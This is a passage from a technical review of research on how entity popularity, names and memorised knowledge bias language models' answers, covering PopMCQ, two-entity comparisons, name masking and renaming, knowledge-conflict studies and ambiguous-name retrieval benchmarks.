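Every distractor in the popular trap is more famous than the correct answer, so even a model that picked letters at random would choose a more famous option in 100% of its errors. The researchers report a rate of 99.8% on questions whose answers the models knew.

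The correlation has the same problem. Suppose a model has accuracy *p*, every correct pick has a lower popularity score than every wrong pick, and no two picks have the same score. The Spearman correlation is then

$$\rho = -\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

whatever the model's reasons for choosing. Random guessing gives *p* = 0.25 and a correlation of −0.75. The conditions nearly hold in the popular trap, where correct answers mostly have low scores and distractors have high ones. On EntityQuestions, the formula gives −0.77 for Phi-4, −0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.82 for Qwen2.5-32B, and the reported values are −0.75, −0.78 and −0.82. For these models, the correlation contains almost no information beyond their accuracy.

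DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered 31.1% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, for which the formula predicts a correlation of −0.80. The reported value is −0.89. The correlation can be stronger than the formula predicts when picks have tied scores, which happens here because the most famous option in each question always scores exactly 1. The extra 0.09 could therefore mean that the model favored the single most famous option, or that several distractors in the same question often had the top score.

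The high-popularity rate looks like better evidence, because it distinguishes between the distractors. DeepSeek-V2-Lite got 68.9% of the questions wrong. If its errors had been spread evenly over the three distractors, two thirds of them would have gone to the two most famous options, for a rate of 46%. The reported rate of 66% is 20 points higher. But the same excess appears in every model, including some that were close to guessing. These are the results for five models on MuSiQue:

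| Model | Picked the answer (least famous) | Picked one of the two most famous | Picked the remaining distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 26.1% | 70.7% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 26.1% | 69.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.1% | 66.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.5% | 51.7% | 2.8% |
| Phi-4 | 52.6% | 44.6% | 2.8% |

The last column is 100% minus the other two. Falcon-7B answered 27.1% of the questions with random distractors correctly, so it seems to know few of the answers. It picked the least famous option eight times as often as the next least famous one, but if it guessed with a preference for fame, it should pick that option least often.

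A likely explanation is that the distractors often had the same or nearly the same popularity score, so the ranking counted all three as "most famous". The popularity gaps are consistent with this. Dividing each model's gap by its error rate and adding the average score of the correct answers (0.20) gives the approximate score of its wrong picks, which is between 0.93 and 0.95 for all five models, although they differ greatly in accuracy. If this explanation is right, nearly every error counts as a high-popularity pick, and the rate measures little more than how often a model is wrong.

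### Questions the models can answer without options

To separate bias from ignorance, the researchers first asked five models the MuSiQue questions without any options. They then looked at the popular trap for only those questions that the model had answered correctly. This is a sensible control, and about half of the multiple-choice answers were still wrong. The errors, however, show little preference for the more famous distractors:

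| Model | Accuracy on known answers | High-popularity rate | Rate if errors were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.0% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 31.0% | 29.0% |
| Phi-4 | 65.0% | 25.0% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42.0% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 58.5% | 44.3% |

For four of the five models, the rate is within two points of an even spread. Only Gemma-2-9B shows a clear excess.

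These figures conflict with those for all 874 questions. DeepSeek-V2-Lite picked the least famous distractor on 2.9% of the full set, or about 25 questions, but on 21% of the 258 questions whose answers it knew, or about 54. The second count can't be larger than the first, because the 258 questions are part of the full set. The rates for Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 conflict in the same way. The researchers may have treated tied scores differently in the two analyses, but until someone recomputes the rates, neither set is a reliable measure of the bias.

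A model that can name the answer without being given options should also recognise it in a list, so the errors need an explanation. They could come from a preference for famous names, from small models handling lettered options badly, or from GPT-4o writing convincing wrong answers. Accuracy on the same known questions with random distractors would help to decide between these explanations, but the researchers do not report it.

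The researchers also report that models are overconfident about famous options, but their results do not suggest that fame makes models more confident. In the popular trap on MuSiQue, models gave an average probability of 52% to picks with a popularity score above 0.7, and only 3.5% of those picks were right. Such picks are almost certain to be wrong because only 4.2% of MuSiQue's correct answers have a score that high. Models were about as confident in their other picks, which suggests that they can't tell when they are wrong.

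### Whether famous distractors lower accuracy

Replacing random distractors with famous ones raised the open-weight models' average accuracy from 42.5% to 43.8%, although accuracy should have fallen if famous wrong answers attract models. On MuSiQue, Llama-3-8B went from 44.9% to 45.5%. On EntityQuestions, all 22 models did better with the famous distractors, and Phi-2 improved from 45.5% to 67.9%.

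The researchers suggest that some world-famous names have so little to do with the question that a model can easily rule them out. They argue that this doesn't affect their claim, which is about which wrong answers the model chooses, not how often it errs. But in the popular trap, the design largely determines which wrong answers the model chooses. Their explanation also implies that the distractors differ between versions in plausibility as well as fame. GPT-4o's plausibility ratings correlate only weakly with popularity (about 0.2), but this is an average over all the candidates and does not show that the three most famous are as plausible as three random ones.

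Among the versions with a named answer, accuracy fell noticeably only in the direct contest, by 2.4 points on average. On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 41.0% to 34.8%. If fame caused this loss, three very famous distractors should lower accuracy at least as much, but they don't. The moderately famous candidates may be harder to rule out.

The reverse control was meant to make the correct answer the most famous option, so a model drawn to fame should do much better there than in the popular trap. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 43.3%. This comparison is weaker than it appears, because when a question had too few candidates less famous than its answer, the researchers used the random distractors instead. As a result, the popularity gap on MuSiQue averages +0.026, although it could never be positive if the answer were always the most famous option. The researchers don't report what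 proportion of questions used the random distractors.

They also point out that, of the questions a model gets wrong in the popular trap, it gets about 29% right in the reverse control, and they take this as proof that the model knew the answer. But a model that guessed would get 25% of them right the second time. With the random distractors, the figure is 27%.

The version with "None of the above" is a fairer test because all the names are wrong and they differ widely in fame. In one breakdown, models correctly chose "None of the above" 11% of the time and chose the most famous name 34% of the time. The researchers emphasise that models chose the famous name three times as often as the correct answer, but most of that difference reflects reluctance to choose "None of the above". The two obscure names received the other 55%, an average of 27.5% each, so the famous name led that average by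 about 6.5 points.

That modest lead is PopMCQ's most direct estimate of open-weight models' preference for famous names. Part of it may reflect plausibility, since GPT-4o rated famous candidates slightly more plausible. The averages over all models and datasets show no lead. The two most famous options received 56.3% of the picks, compared with the 57.0% they would have received if the errors had been spread evenly.

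### Commercial models on the same questions

The pattern is different for the stronger models in the study. The researchers gave the MuSiQue questions to five more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. All three lost accuracy in the popular trap:

| Model | Accuracy, random distractors | Accuracy, popular trap | Reported high-popularity rate in the trap | Highest rate possible |
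|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 50.5% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 52.1% | 44.6% |
| o1-mini | 70.1% | 64.5% | 44.8% | 35.5% |

Losses of six or seven points on 874 questions are too large to be due to chance. In the reverse control, Claude scored 67.3% and Gemini 64.6%, so accuracy was higher when the answer was more famous, as expected if models are biased toward fame. Taken alone, these results are the strongest evidence in PopMCQ that models choose famous wrong answers.

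The last two columns cast doubt on these results. The correct answer in the popular trap is never one of the two most famous options, so Claude, with a reported accuracy of 58.7%, can pick those options at most 41.3% of the time. Its reported rate is 50.5%, and the other two models' rates are also too high for their accuracies. Either the accuracies or the rates must be wrong, or the researchers measured one of them differently for these models.

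It is also unclear why famous distractors would hurt strong models and not weak ones. If irrelevant famous names are easy to rule out, stronger models should do so more easily. The researchers credit o1-mini's smaller loss to its reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers and had the largest loss. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the tests would need to be repeated on current models even if the figures were consistent.

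### Comparing two entities

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, avoided the main problem with PopMCQ by making fame point to the right answer exactly as often as to the wrong one. They asked models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" for ten kinds of entity, and measured popularity with a ranking based on page views. In the real world, the entity with the higher value is often, but not always, the more popular one:

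| What the question compares | Number of entities | Pairs in which the higher value belongs to the more popular entity |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic number of elements | 118 | 24% |
| Height of buildings | 1,000 | 50% |
| Elevation of mountains | 997 | 56% |
| Followers of people on social media | 999 | 58% |
| Heat of peppers | 45 | 61% |
| Length of rivers | 999 | 61% |
| Students at universities | 1,000 | 61% |
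| Population of cities | 1,000 | 63% |
| Capacity of stadiums | 999 | 65% |
| Population of countries | 196 | 68% |

Choosing the more famous name would therefore beat guessing on most of these questions, except those about elements, because light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are the best known.

Ten open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters compared the entities in each pair twelve times, using six wordings with the entities listed in both orders. Three wordings asked for the higher value and three for the lower. The researchers also asked the models for the numbers themselves, such as the length of each river. Comparing these numbers gave the correct answer more often than asking the models directly, so models often chose the wrong entity even when their own numbers implied the right one.

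To find out what drove those choices, Lehmann and colleagues recorded four yes-or-no facts about each question:

- whether the entity with the higher value is the more popular one;
- whether the prompt mentions it first;
- whether its name is more closely associated with words such as "longest" or "largest";
- whether the model's own numbers rank the pair correctly.

Four such facts give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The researchers kept as many questions from each combination as the smallest group contained. In the resulting *balanced subset*, each cue points to the right answer half the time, regardless of the other three.

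Balancing discards a lot of data. For Llama3-8B, it kept 4,224 of 18,237 answers about rivers but only 96 of 4,699 about countries, probably because the model seldom ranked two countries wrongly. The benefit is that a model that ignores popularity is equally accurate whether popularity points to the right answer or the wrong one, but in PopMCQ's popular trap, even random guessing produces a strong correlation.

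The researchers measured the effect of each cue with a *risk ratio*, a term from epidemiology:

$$RR_F = \frac{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid F = 1)}{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid F = 0)}$$

Here *F* = 1 means that the cue points to the right answer and *F* = 0 that it points to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means that the cue makes no difference. For popularity, the ratio was between about 1.1 and 1.25 in models of all sizes. Order of mention was the strongest of the three surface cues in every model, with a ratio that reached almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B.

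A ratio is easier to judge when it is converted into accuracy. Because each cue is right half the time, a model's overall accuracy on the balanced subset is the average of its accuracy in the two conditions. Suppose that this is 60%:

| Risk ratio | Accuracy when the cue points to the right answer | Accuracy when it points to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 63% | 57% |
| 1.25 | 67% | 53% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |

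In this example, fame makes a difference of roughly 6 to 13 points, and order of mention makes a difference of 40 points in the most extreme case. The order figure is slightly inflated because the researchers report it as a number above 1 whichever position a model prefers, so a model with no preference would tend to score a little above 1, though well below 2.

The ratios are not suitable for ranking models by bias because they also depend on each model's starting accuracy. The ratio equals 1 + Δ/*p*₀, where *p*₀ is accuracy when the cue is misleading and Δ is the gain in points when it is helpful. A gain of 10 points gives a ratio of 1.2 for a model that starts at 50%, but 1.125 for one that starts at 80%.

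Balancing also controls only for the cues that the researchers recorded. They calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to account for each effect. For popularity, a fairly weak factor would be enough, linked to both the cue and the correct answers by risk ratios of about 1.1 to 1.6. One such factor could be the size of the difference between the two entities. Mount Everest is famous because it is so high, so pairs in which the more famous mountain is the higher one may include more easy comparisons. The popularity effect is consistent but small, and part of it may not be due to fame.

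### Names that often occur with the question's words

Besides an entity's popularity, how often its name appears with other words in the question can also bias a model's answer. Kang and Choi reported in 2023 that language models tend to prefer words that frequently co-occur with the subject of a question over the correct answer. For example, a model might name Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two names often appear in the same texts. Toronto is also more famous than Ottawa, so this error could come from either bias.

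Lehmann and colleagues separated the two by including association as its own cue. They used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words that appear in similar contexts. For each kind of entity, they averaged the embeddings of five words for high values, such as "longest", and did the same with five words for low values, such as "shortest". An entity's score is how much closer its name's embedding is to the first average than to the second.

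This score can be badly misleading. It suggests that the Mystic River (113 km) is longer than the Bega River (256 km), and that the Red Fort in Delhi (33 m) is taller than the Colonius tower in Cologne (266 m). Its effect on the models was the weakest of the four, with risk ratios of about 1.05 to 1.15. The embeddings only approximate how often words occur together in the models' training text, so the true effect of co-occurrence may be larger.

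### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

The popularity effect persisted in larger models, but their own knowledge mattered more. The risk ratio for having the right numbers rose to around 1.5 in the largest ones. To see which cues each model followed, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict its choices from popularity, association and order alone. On average, these predictions were right 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. For the smallest models, they were more accurate than predictions based on the models' own numbers.

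The researchers then examined questions where the surface cues and the model's numbers pointed to different entities. Larger models mostly followed their numbers when the two numbers were far apart, and tended to follow the surface cues when the numbers were close or unreliable. The smallest models barely made this distinction. Choosing the more famous entity can be reasonable for a model that doesn't know the answer, since that choice is right more than half the time for most of the ten attributes, but the small models did so even when they had usable numbers.

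This also explains why some mid-sized models did worse than their knowledge would suggest. The numbers from Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B ranked pairs more accurately than those from some much larger models, but the two smaller models' direct answers were less accurate because they followed the surface cues more often.

Lehmann and colleagues also ran the three Qwen3 models with and without step-by-step reasoning, a direct comparison missing from the tests of reasoning models with planted text. Reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points. In the 8B and 32B models, the effects of popularity, association and order all became negligible. In the 1.7B model, the effects of popularity and association barely changed, and order still had a large effect. In this task at least, a sufficiently capable model can largely overcome its preference for famous names by reasoning step by step.

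A model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of how it reaches its answer. In a sample that the researchers read, models often seemed to decide first and then produce numbers that supported the decision. Sometimes these numbers differed from the ones they gave when asked directly. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave the height of Mount Davis as 2,160 metres, which would make it higher than Grand Colombier. While reasoning about which of the two is lower, it gave 1,482 metres for Mount Davis and 1,547 for Grand Colombier, and correctly chose Mount Davis. The real height of Mount Davis is 979 metres, so the second figure was still about 500 metres too high.

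## Hiding, swapping and sharing names

A question about the Danube and the Nile has to name them, and the model associates each name with whatever it has learned about that river. To measure a name's effect, researchers change the name and keep the rest of the text. They can replace it with a meaningless marker or another name. They can also ask about a name that two entities share, so that only the rest of the question identifies the right one.

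### Replacing names with markers

Hermann and colleagues hid the names in their CNN and Daily Mail questions because a model could otherwise answer some of them without reading the story. Their examples include "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X" and "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" A simple language model trained on Daily Mail text would answer "cancer" to both, since the newspaper often writes about curing it.

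Their procedure first uses a coreference program to find the expressions in a story that refer to the same entity. It then replaces each group of expressions with one marker, such as *ent212*. Finally, it shuffles the markers every time it loads the question, so *ent212* may stand for a television presenter on one pass through the training data and a bank on the next.

One question is "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says." According to the story, the BBC dropped Clarkson, the host of *Top Gear*, for attacking the producer Oisin Tymon. Someone who remembers the news can identify Producer X without reading the story. In the anonymised version, the question is about *ent212* and the answer is *ent193*, so a reader needs the story to connect them.

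Shuffled markers stop a model from using what it knows about particular people or habitually answering with a particular name. They don't change how often each entity appears in the passage, and may even make counting easier, because "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson" become the same marker. In the lines that Hermann and colleagues print, Clarkson and the BBC each occur twice and Tymon once. The exclusive-frequency rule ignores entities named in the question, so it would answer "the BBC". Hermann and colleagues conclude that performance on the anonymised questions "truly measures reading comprehension capability", which is too strong, because a model can still answer many of them by counting names.

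Hiding names also has drawbacks. It discards real knowledge, which Hermann and colleagues agree a finished product should use. It also turns the coreference program's mistakes into wrong answers. In one story, the program gave "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" different markers. The model chose one and the answer key had the other, so the answer was marked wrong.

Welbl and colleagues hid only the answer options. They used 100 placeholders, which stay the same within a question but change between questions. They did this for WikiHop and for MedHop, a companion dataset in which a model reads research abstracts and works out which drug interacts with a given one. The scores are accuracy:

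| Method | WikiHop, real names | WikiHop, placeholders | MedHop, real names | MedHop, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 11.5 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 14.1 |
| Most common answer for the relation | 38.8 | 12.0 | 58.4 | 10.4 |
| Pairings of document and answer | 36.7 | 7.4 | 44.9 | 15.2 |
| Option mentioned most often | 10.6 | 13.9 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| FastQA | 25.7 | 35.8 | 23.1 | 31.3 |
| BiDAF | 42.9 | 54.5 | 47.8 | 33.7 |

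With placeholders, the two rules that depend on particular names lost their advantage, but both neural readers did better on WikiHop. Welbl and colleagues explain that the answer is easier to select because it is now one word out of a hundred instead of a phrase. MedHop's drug names were already single words, and BiDAF lost 14 points there, as one would expect if it had learned which drugs are common answers. But FastQA gained on MedHop as well as WikiHop, so this explanation is incomplete.

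Placeholders can also give the model a new cue by showing it which words are candidates. When Welbl and colleagues gave BiDAF only the documents that lead to the right answer, it scored 99.3% on MedHop with placeholders, since those documents contain few other candidates. The change in a score after masking therefore reflects both the loss of old shortcuts and the gain of new ones.

### Giving an entity a different name

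Renaming avoids the artificial look of markers. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, changed the name of the answer throughout the passage, the question and the answer key. The rest of the text stays the same, so a model that reads it should select the same span as before. The new names came from three sources: the answers to other test questions, databases of real names, and random letters such as "Uqlcs". These are BERT's exact-match scores on questions whose answers are people, organisations or places:

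| Dataset | Original name | Answer to another question | Name from a database | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

BERT lost little on the first three datasets, where people marked the answers in the passages. For SearchQA and TriviaQA, programs labeled any document containing the answer as support for it. Many of these documents may not support the answer, so a model trained on them benefits less from looking for evidence. Yan and colleagues suggest that it instead learns facts or habits tied to particular names, such as choosing the British author Jack Higgins whenever the passage mentions him and the question asks for an author.

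Comparing the three kinds of replacement name helps separate the causes. On TriviaQA, BERT lost 14 points when the new name was a common answer, a swap that removes only what the model had learned about the original entity. The loss grew by another 9 points with less familiar real names and by another 25 with random letters. Some of the 14-point loss may come from faulty edits, since only 87% of the substitutions of people's names were valid in a hand check of 30 TriviaQA examples.

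BERT mostly failed by choosing a different entity. Its scores, combined with the reported breakdown of its errors, show that it chose an entirely wrong span on about 18% of the original TriviaQA questions, 38% when names were replaced with others from a database, and 65% when they were replaced with random letters. It could not answer with the original name, which no longer appeared in the passage.

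New place names caused the largest losses. On TriviaQA, they lowered BERT's score by 36 points, compared with 19 for names of people and 17 for names of organisations. Yan and colleagues point out that the training data contains far fewer place names (12,000, against 54,000 names of people), so the model has had less training in handling unfamiliar ones. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, put African names into SQuAD 2 and found that people's names were especially difficult and that larger models were comparatively robust. Yan and colleagues, however, saw similar losses in large and small versions. The two tests used different names and datasets, so neither result is likely to hold in general.

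The origin of a name mattered as well. On TriviaQA questions about people, BERT scored 54.6 with American names and 44.8 with Chinese ones. The gap was smaller for SpanBERT, a related model trained to fill in whole missing phrases, which scored 69.1 and 65.2. Among American first names, common ones did no better than rare ones. Here "common" means that many people have the name, not that any of them is famous.

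### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

A generative model writes its answer instead of selecting a span, so it can give a name that the passage no longer contains. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used this ability to test whether a model answers from the passage or from memory. One passage says that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The expected answer was then "Taiwan", but the model answered "Germany".

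They used four kinds of replacement, illustrated by a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven:

| Replacement | Example |
|---|---|
| Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter |
| An entity of the same type from the dataset | Mary Quant |
| An entity of a different type | The United Nations |
| An entity of the same type with a chosen popularity | John Wayne |

Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then measured how often it gave the original answer ($p_o$) and how often the substitute ($p_s$), and combined the two in the *memorisation ratio*:

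$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

If a model gives the original answer to 20 of 100 questions, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The other 30 answers do not affect the ratio, although most of them are wrong.

The main model, a version of the language model T5 trained on Natural Questions, had a ratio of 29.5% on altered training questions. On new questions, the ratio was 27.1% when the answer also occurred in the training set, but only 1.5% when it did not. Most of the memorised answers therefore seem to have come from the question-answering examples rather than the general text T5 was trained on earlier. A model trained on NewsQA gave the original answer up to 75% of the time.

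Larger models memorised more, with the ratio rising from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. This held for both training questions and new questions with familiar answers. Training with poorly matched passages also raised the ratio, presumably because a model learns to ignore passages that seldom help. An extractive reader had a ratio near zero, as expected, but still gave a third answer at least 15% of the time.

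Fame had a different effect here than in PopMCQ. For questions about people, Longpre and colleagues sorted possible substitutes into five groups by Wikipedia page views. The more famous the name substituted into the passage, the more often the model gave it as the answer. With obscure substitutes, the model more often returned the original answer or something else. This pattern held only for questions whose answers had been seen in training.

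Entity type also had a strong effect. When a word or name replaced a date or number, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training examples. Longpre and colleagues note that a model may be right not to rely on a passage altered this way.

Some failures come from the edits themselves. Human checkers found the intended answer in 91% of the original passages and 82% of those with a same-type substitute. On the edited passages, the model sometimes gave neither the original answer nor the substitute, and in a sample of 40 such answers, nearly half did not appear in the passage. One edit replaced "The Crazy Chicken" with "Chile", so the passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

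### Whether recent models follow the passage

Results from later experiments vary widely on how often models follow a text that contradicts what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of this variation to the quality and amount of evidence. It cites Xie and colleagues (2024), who wrote fluent texts supporting a false answer and found that models followed them 96% of the time. Longpre and colleagues changed only one name, so the rest of the passage still fit the old answer.

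A model can also go wrong by following the text. The same work cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues (2025) that tested GPT-5.2 on tasks that call for its own knowledge. The model's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained highly plausible conflicting text.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open-weight models on prompts that make a false statement and then ask about it. One prompt, for example, states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The tests used 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets about five other kinds of fact. On average, models gave the memorised answer 58% of the time for official languages, 30% for capitals and 7% for company founders. The figure for founders is low partly because the models did not know some of them.

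Larger models again relied more on memory (the rank correlation between size and the rate of memorised answers was 0.53). In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised answer was also clearly more common for countries whose names occur often in ordinary text. Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much text that they learned even rarely mentioned countries well, or that general word counts are a poor guide to their training data.

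The frequency of the false answer may also matter, but in the opposite direction from Longpre and colleagues' result. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that models were more likely to keep the memorised capital when the false one was a frequently mentioned city. One possible reason is that a model has learned enough about London to rule out its being in Poland, but too little about an obscure town to do the same.

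These rates depend on the prompt and on how the model was trained. Replacing the one-line false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the text more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 points (80 according to the abstract), with the largest shift in Qwen3-14B. Training a raw model to be an assistant lowered this rate by about 13 points in the Qwen3 family but raised it by 21 in Ministral-3 Instruct.

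*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2026) replaces every entity in a passage, so that the passage describes an invented event instead of contradicting a real one. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each. Each article has ten fictitious versions with new names, dates and numbers. Rules keep these consistent, so that the numbers of dead and injured still add up to the total and events stay in order. Some questions need only a fact from the text, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about time or other inference.

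| Model | Accuracy, real entities | Accuracy, invented entities | Wrong answers on changed reasoning questions that matched the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 3.2% |

All nine models tested did worse with invented entities. The losses were small in points, but Claude's error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. The largest drop in any category was 15.7 points, for one small model on inference questions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the entities, the drops ranged from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

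The last column shows that the models rarely failed by repeating the remembered answer. Longpre and colleagues changed only the answer and kept the setting of the original event, so their results do not contradict this. When Tighidet and colleagues varied the share of entities they replaced, accuracy fell as the share rose towards half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. Texts that mix real and invented facts thus seem harder for the models than entirely invented ones.

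It is unclear why invented entities lower accuracy. Unfamiliar names may be harder to process, as Yan and colleagues' random letters were for BERT. On questions whose answers stayed the same in the invented version, only three of the nine models did significantly worse, which suggests that strange names alone do limited harm. However, the models could still have used memory on those questions, because the remembered answer was correct. More reasoning effort did not close the accuracy gap. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at high effort, a difference that could be due to chance. Newer, stronger models may have smaller gaps.

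### Two entities with one name

In the swapping tests, a model errs when it answers from memory instead of from the text it was given. When two entities share a name, a model can answer accurately from a text and still be wrong because the text is about the other entity. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) tests for this problem in retrievers, the search programs that choose documents for a reader model.

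Their example is Abe Lincoln, the name of both an American president and a trombonist. They asked a retriever called BLINK, "Which battle did Abe Lincoln fight in?" It ranked the president's Wikipedia article first, but that could be because it always ranks the president first. They then asked, "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" BLINK again put the president first, followed by his assassin, John Wilkes Booth. The musician's article came sixth, although the question is clearly about him.

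Chen and colleagues built 7,330 groups of this kind, called AmbER sets (for "ambiguous entity retrieval"). A program searched Wikidata for names shared by several entities and called the one with the most Wikipedia page views the *head* and the others the *tail*. It then wrote questions from templates, using only properties that a single entity in the group has. For example, it could not ask where Abe Lincoln was born, because every Abe Lincoln has a birthplace. The sets are split into two collections, one of people and one of things such as films, songs and companies, with about 19,700 questions in total, plus other tasks built from the same facts.

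Three measures apply to each group. In the Lincoln example, BLINK ranked the right article first for one of two questions, so its accuracy is 50%. The group fails the stricter test, which requires the right article for every question. The musician's question also counts as *entity confusion*, since an article about a namesake ranked above his. The table gives the results for the question-answering task, in per cent:

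| Retriever | People: head | People: tail | People: whole group right | Things: head | Things: tail | Things: whole group right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| DPR | 19.6 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 49.2 | 22.2 | 9.3 |
| BLINK | 40.5 | 24.6 | 6.6 | 44.7 | 24.9 | 10.1 |
| Bootleg | 77.1 | 59.1 | 36.1 | 69.5 | 49.3 | 29.0 |

Every retriever did better on the most famous entity, and the gap widened with the difference in page views. Entity confusion was also far more common for the lesser-known namesakes. In the collection of people, it affected 28.7% of questions about lesser-known namesakes and 3.7% of questions about the most famous ones, even with Bootleg, the best retriever.

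A preference learned from training text can't be the whole cause, because TF-IDF, which only matches words and gives more weight to rare ones, had the largest relative gap. Chen and colleagues suggest that famous entities have longer articles, in which the question's words may occur more often. Seven people were given about 120 questions, with three articles to choose from for each, and were right almost every time, so the questions were not the problem.

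The reader model showed little of this bias once it had the right article. In the collection of things, it scored an F1 of 85.1 on questions about the famous entity and 81.8 on the others. When it was given 20 articles chosen by DPR instead, the scores fell to 31.3 and 20.4. Supplying the right document therefore mostly solves the problem of shared names. Longpre and colleagues' models, however, sometimes answered from memory even when they had the relevant passage.

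### Several namesakes in one prompt

When a question contains a name shared by several entities, even a good retriever may return articles about more than one of them. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested how language models handle such articles. They took groups of namesakes from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and used language models to write 36,098 questions with an average of 2.9 valid answers each. A good reply gives every answer in the documents with the full name of the entity it belongs to.

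One question asks when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. The documents cover Felix Grundy, who served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy, who served from 1929 to 1930. Five models replied in four different ways:

| Model | Reply | Category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Both men, each with his own dates | Complete |
| Mistral 7B | Felix Grundy and his dates | Partial |
| Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 | "Senator Grundy" with Felix's dates | Ambiguous |
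| Llama 2 7B | One senator who served in both periods | Merged |

A fifth category is replies with no answer. Lee and colleagues consider merged answers the most harmful, because these attribute facts about different people to one person. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's share of complete answers from about 38% to 58%, and Mistral 7B's from about 33% to 43%. All the models did much better when they received a document about only one of the entities, so the difficulty is in telling apart entities with the same name, not in finding a fact.

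Three of the five models mentioned only Felix Grundy, but AmbigDocs does not measure whether models prefer the more famous namesake, because Lee and colleagues did not record which entity in each group is better known. They hypothesize that larger models might do worse because their stored knowledge biases them towards certain answers. The results on model size are mixed, since Llama 2 13B did worse than the 7B version but GPT-4 was among the best.

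*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) extends AmbigDocs with documents that contain false or irrelevant information. This makes the task harder because a model should report every answer when the name is ambiguous, but only the true one when a document is wrong. If two documents give different dates for "Senator Grundy", the model has to work out whether they describe two people or contradict each other about one.

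## How a language model retrieves a wrong answer of the right type

The tests described so far change what a model reads and compare its answers, but researchers can also examine or alter the numbers inside the network while it produces an answer. The results suggest why a model that lacks a fact, or retrieves it weakly, still tends to name a city when the question asks for a city. Most of these studies give the model short statements to complete, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Here the Colosseum is the *subject*, and the *relation* is the property in question, its country.

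### How the parts of a model add up to an answer

A language model splits its input into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2 model. Each layer has a set of *attention heads* and an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron). Each head gives every token so far a weight and copies a weighted mix of their numbers, in altered form, to the current position. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions.

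Both parts add their output to the existing list. If $x^{\ell}$ is a token's list after layer $\ell$, then

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

where $a^{\ell}$ is the sum of the heads' outputs and $m^{\ell}$ is the MLP's output. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final token to score every word it could produce next, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

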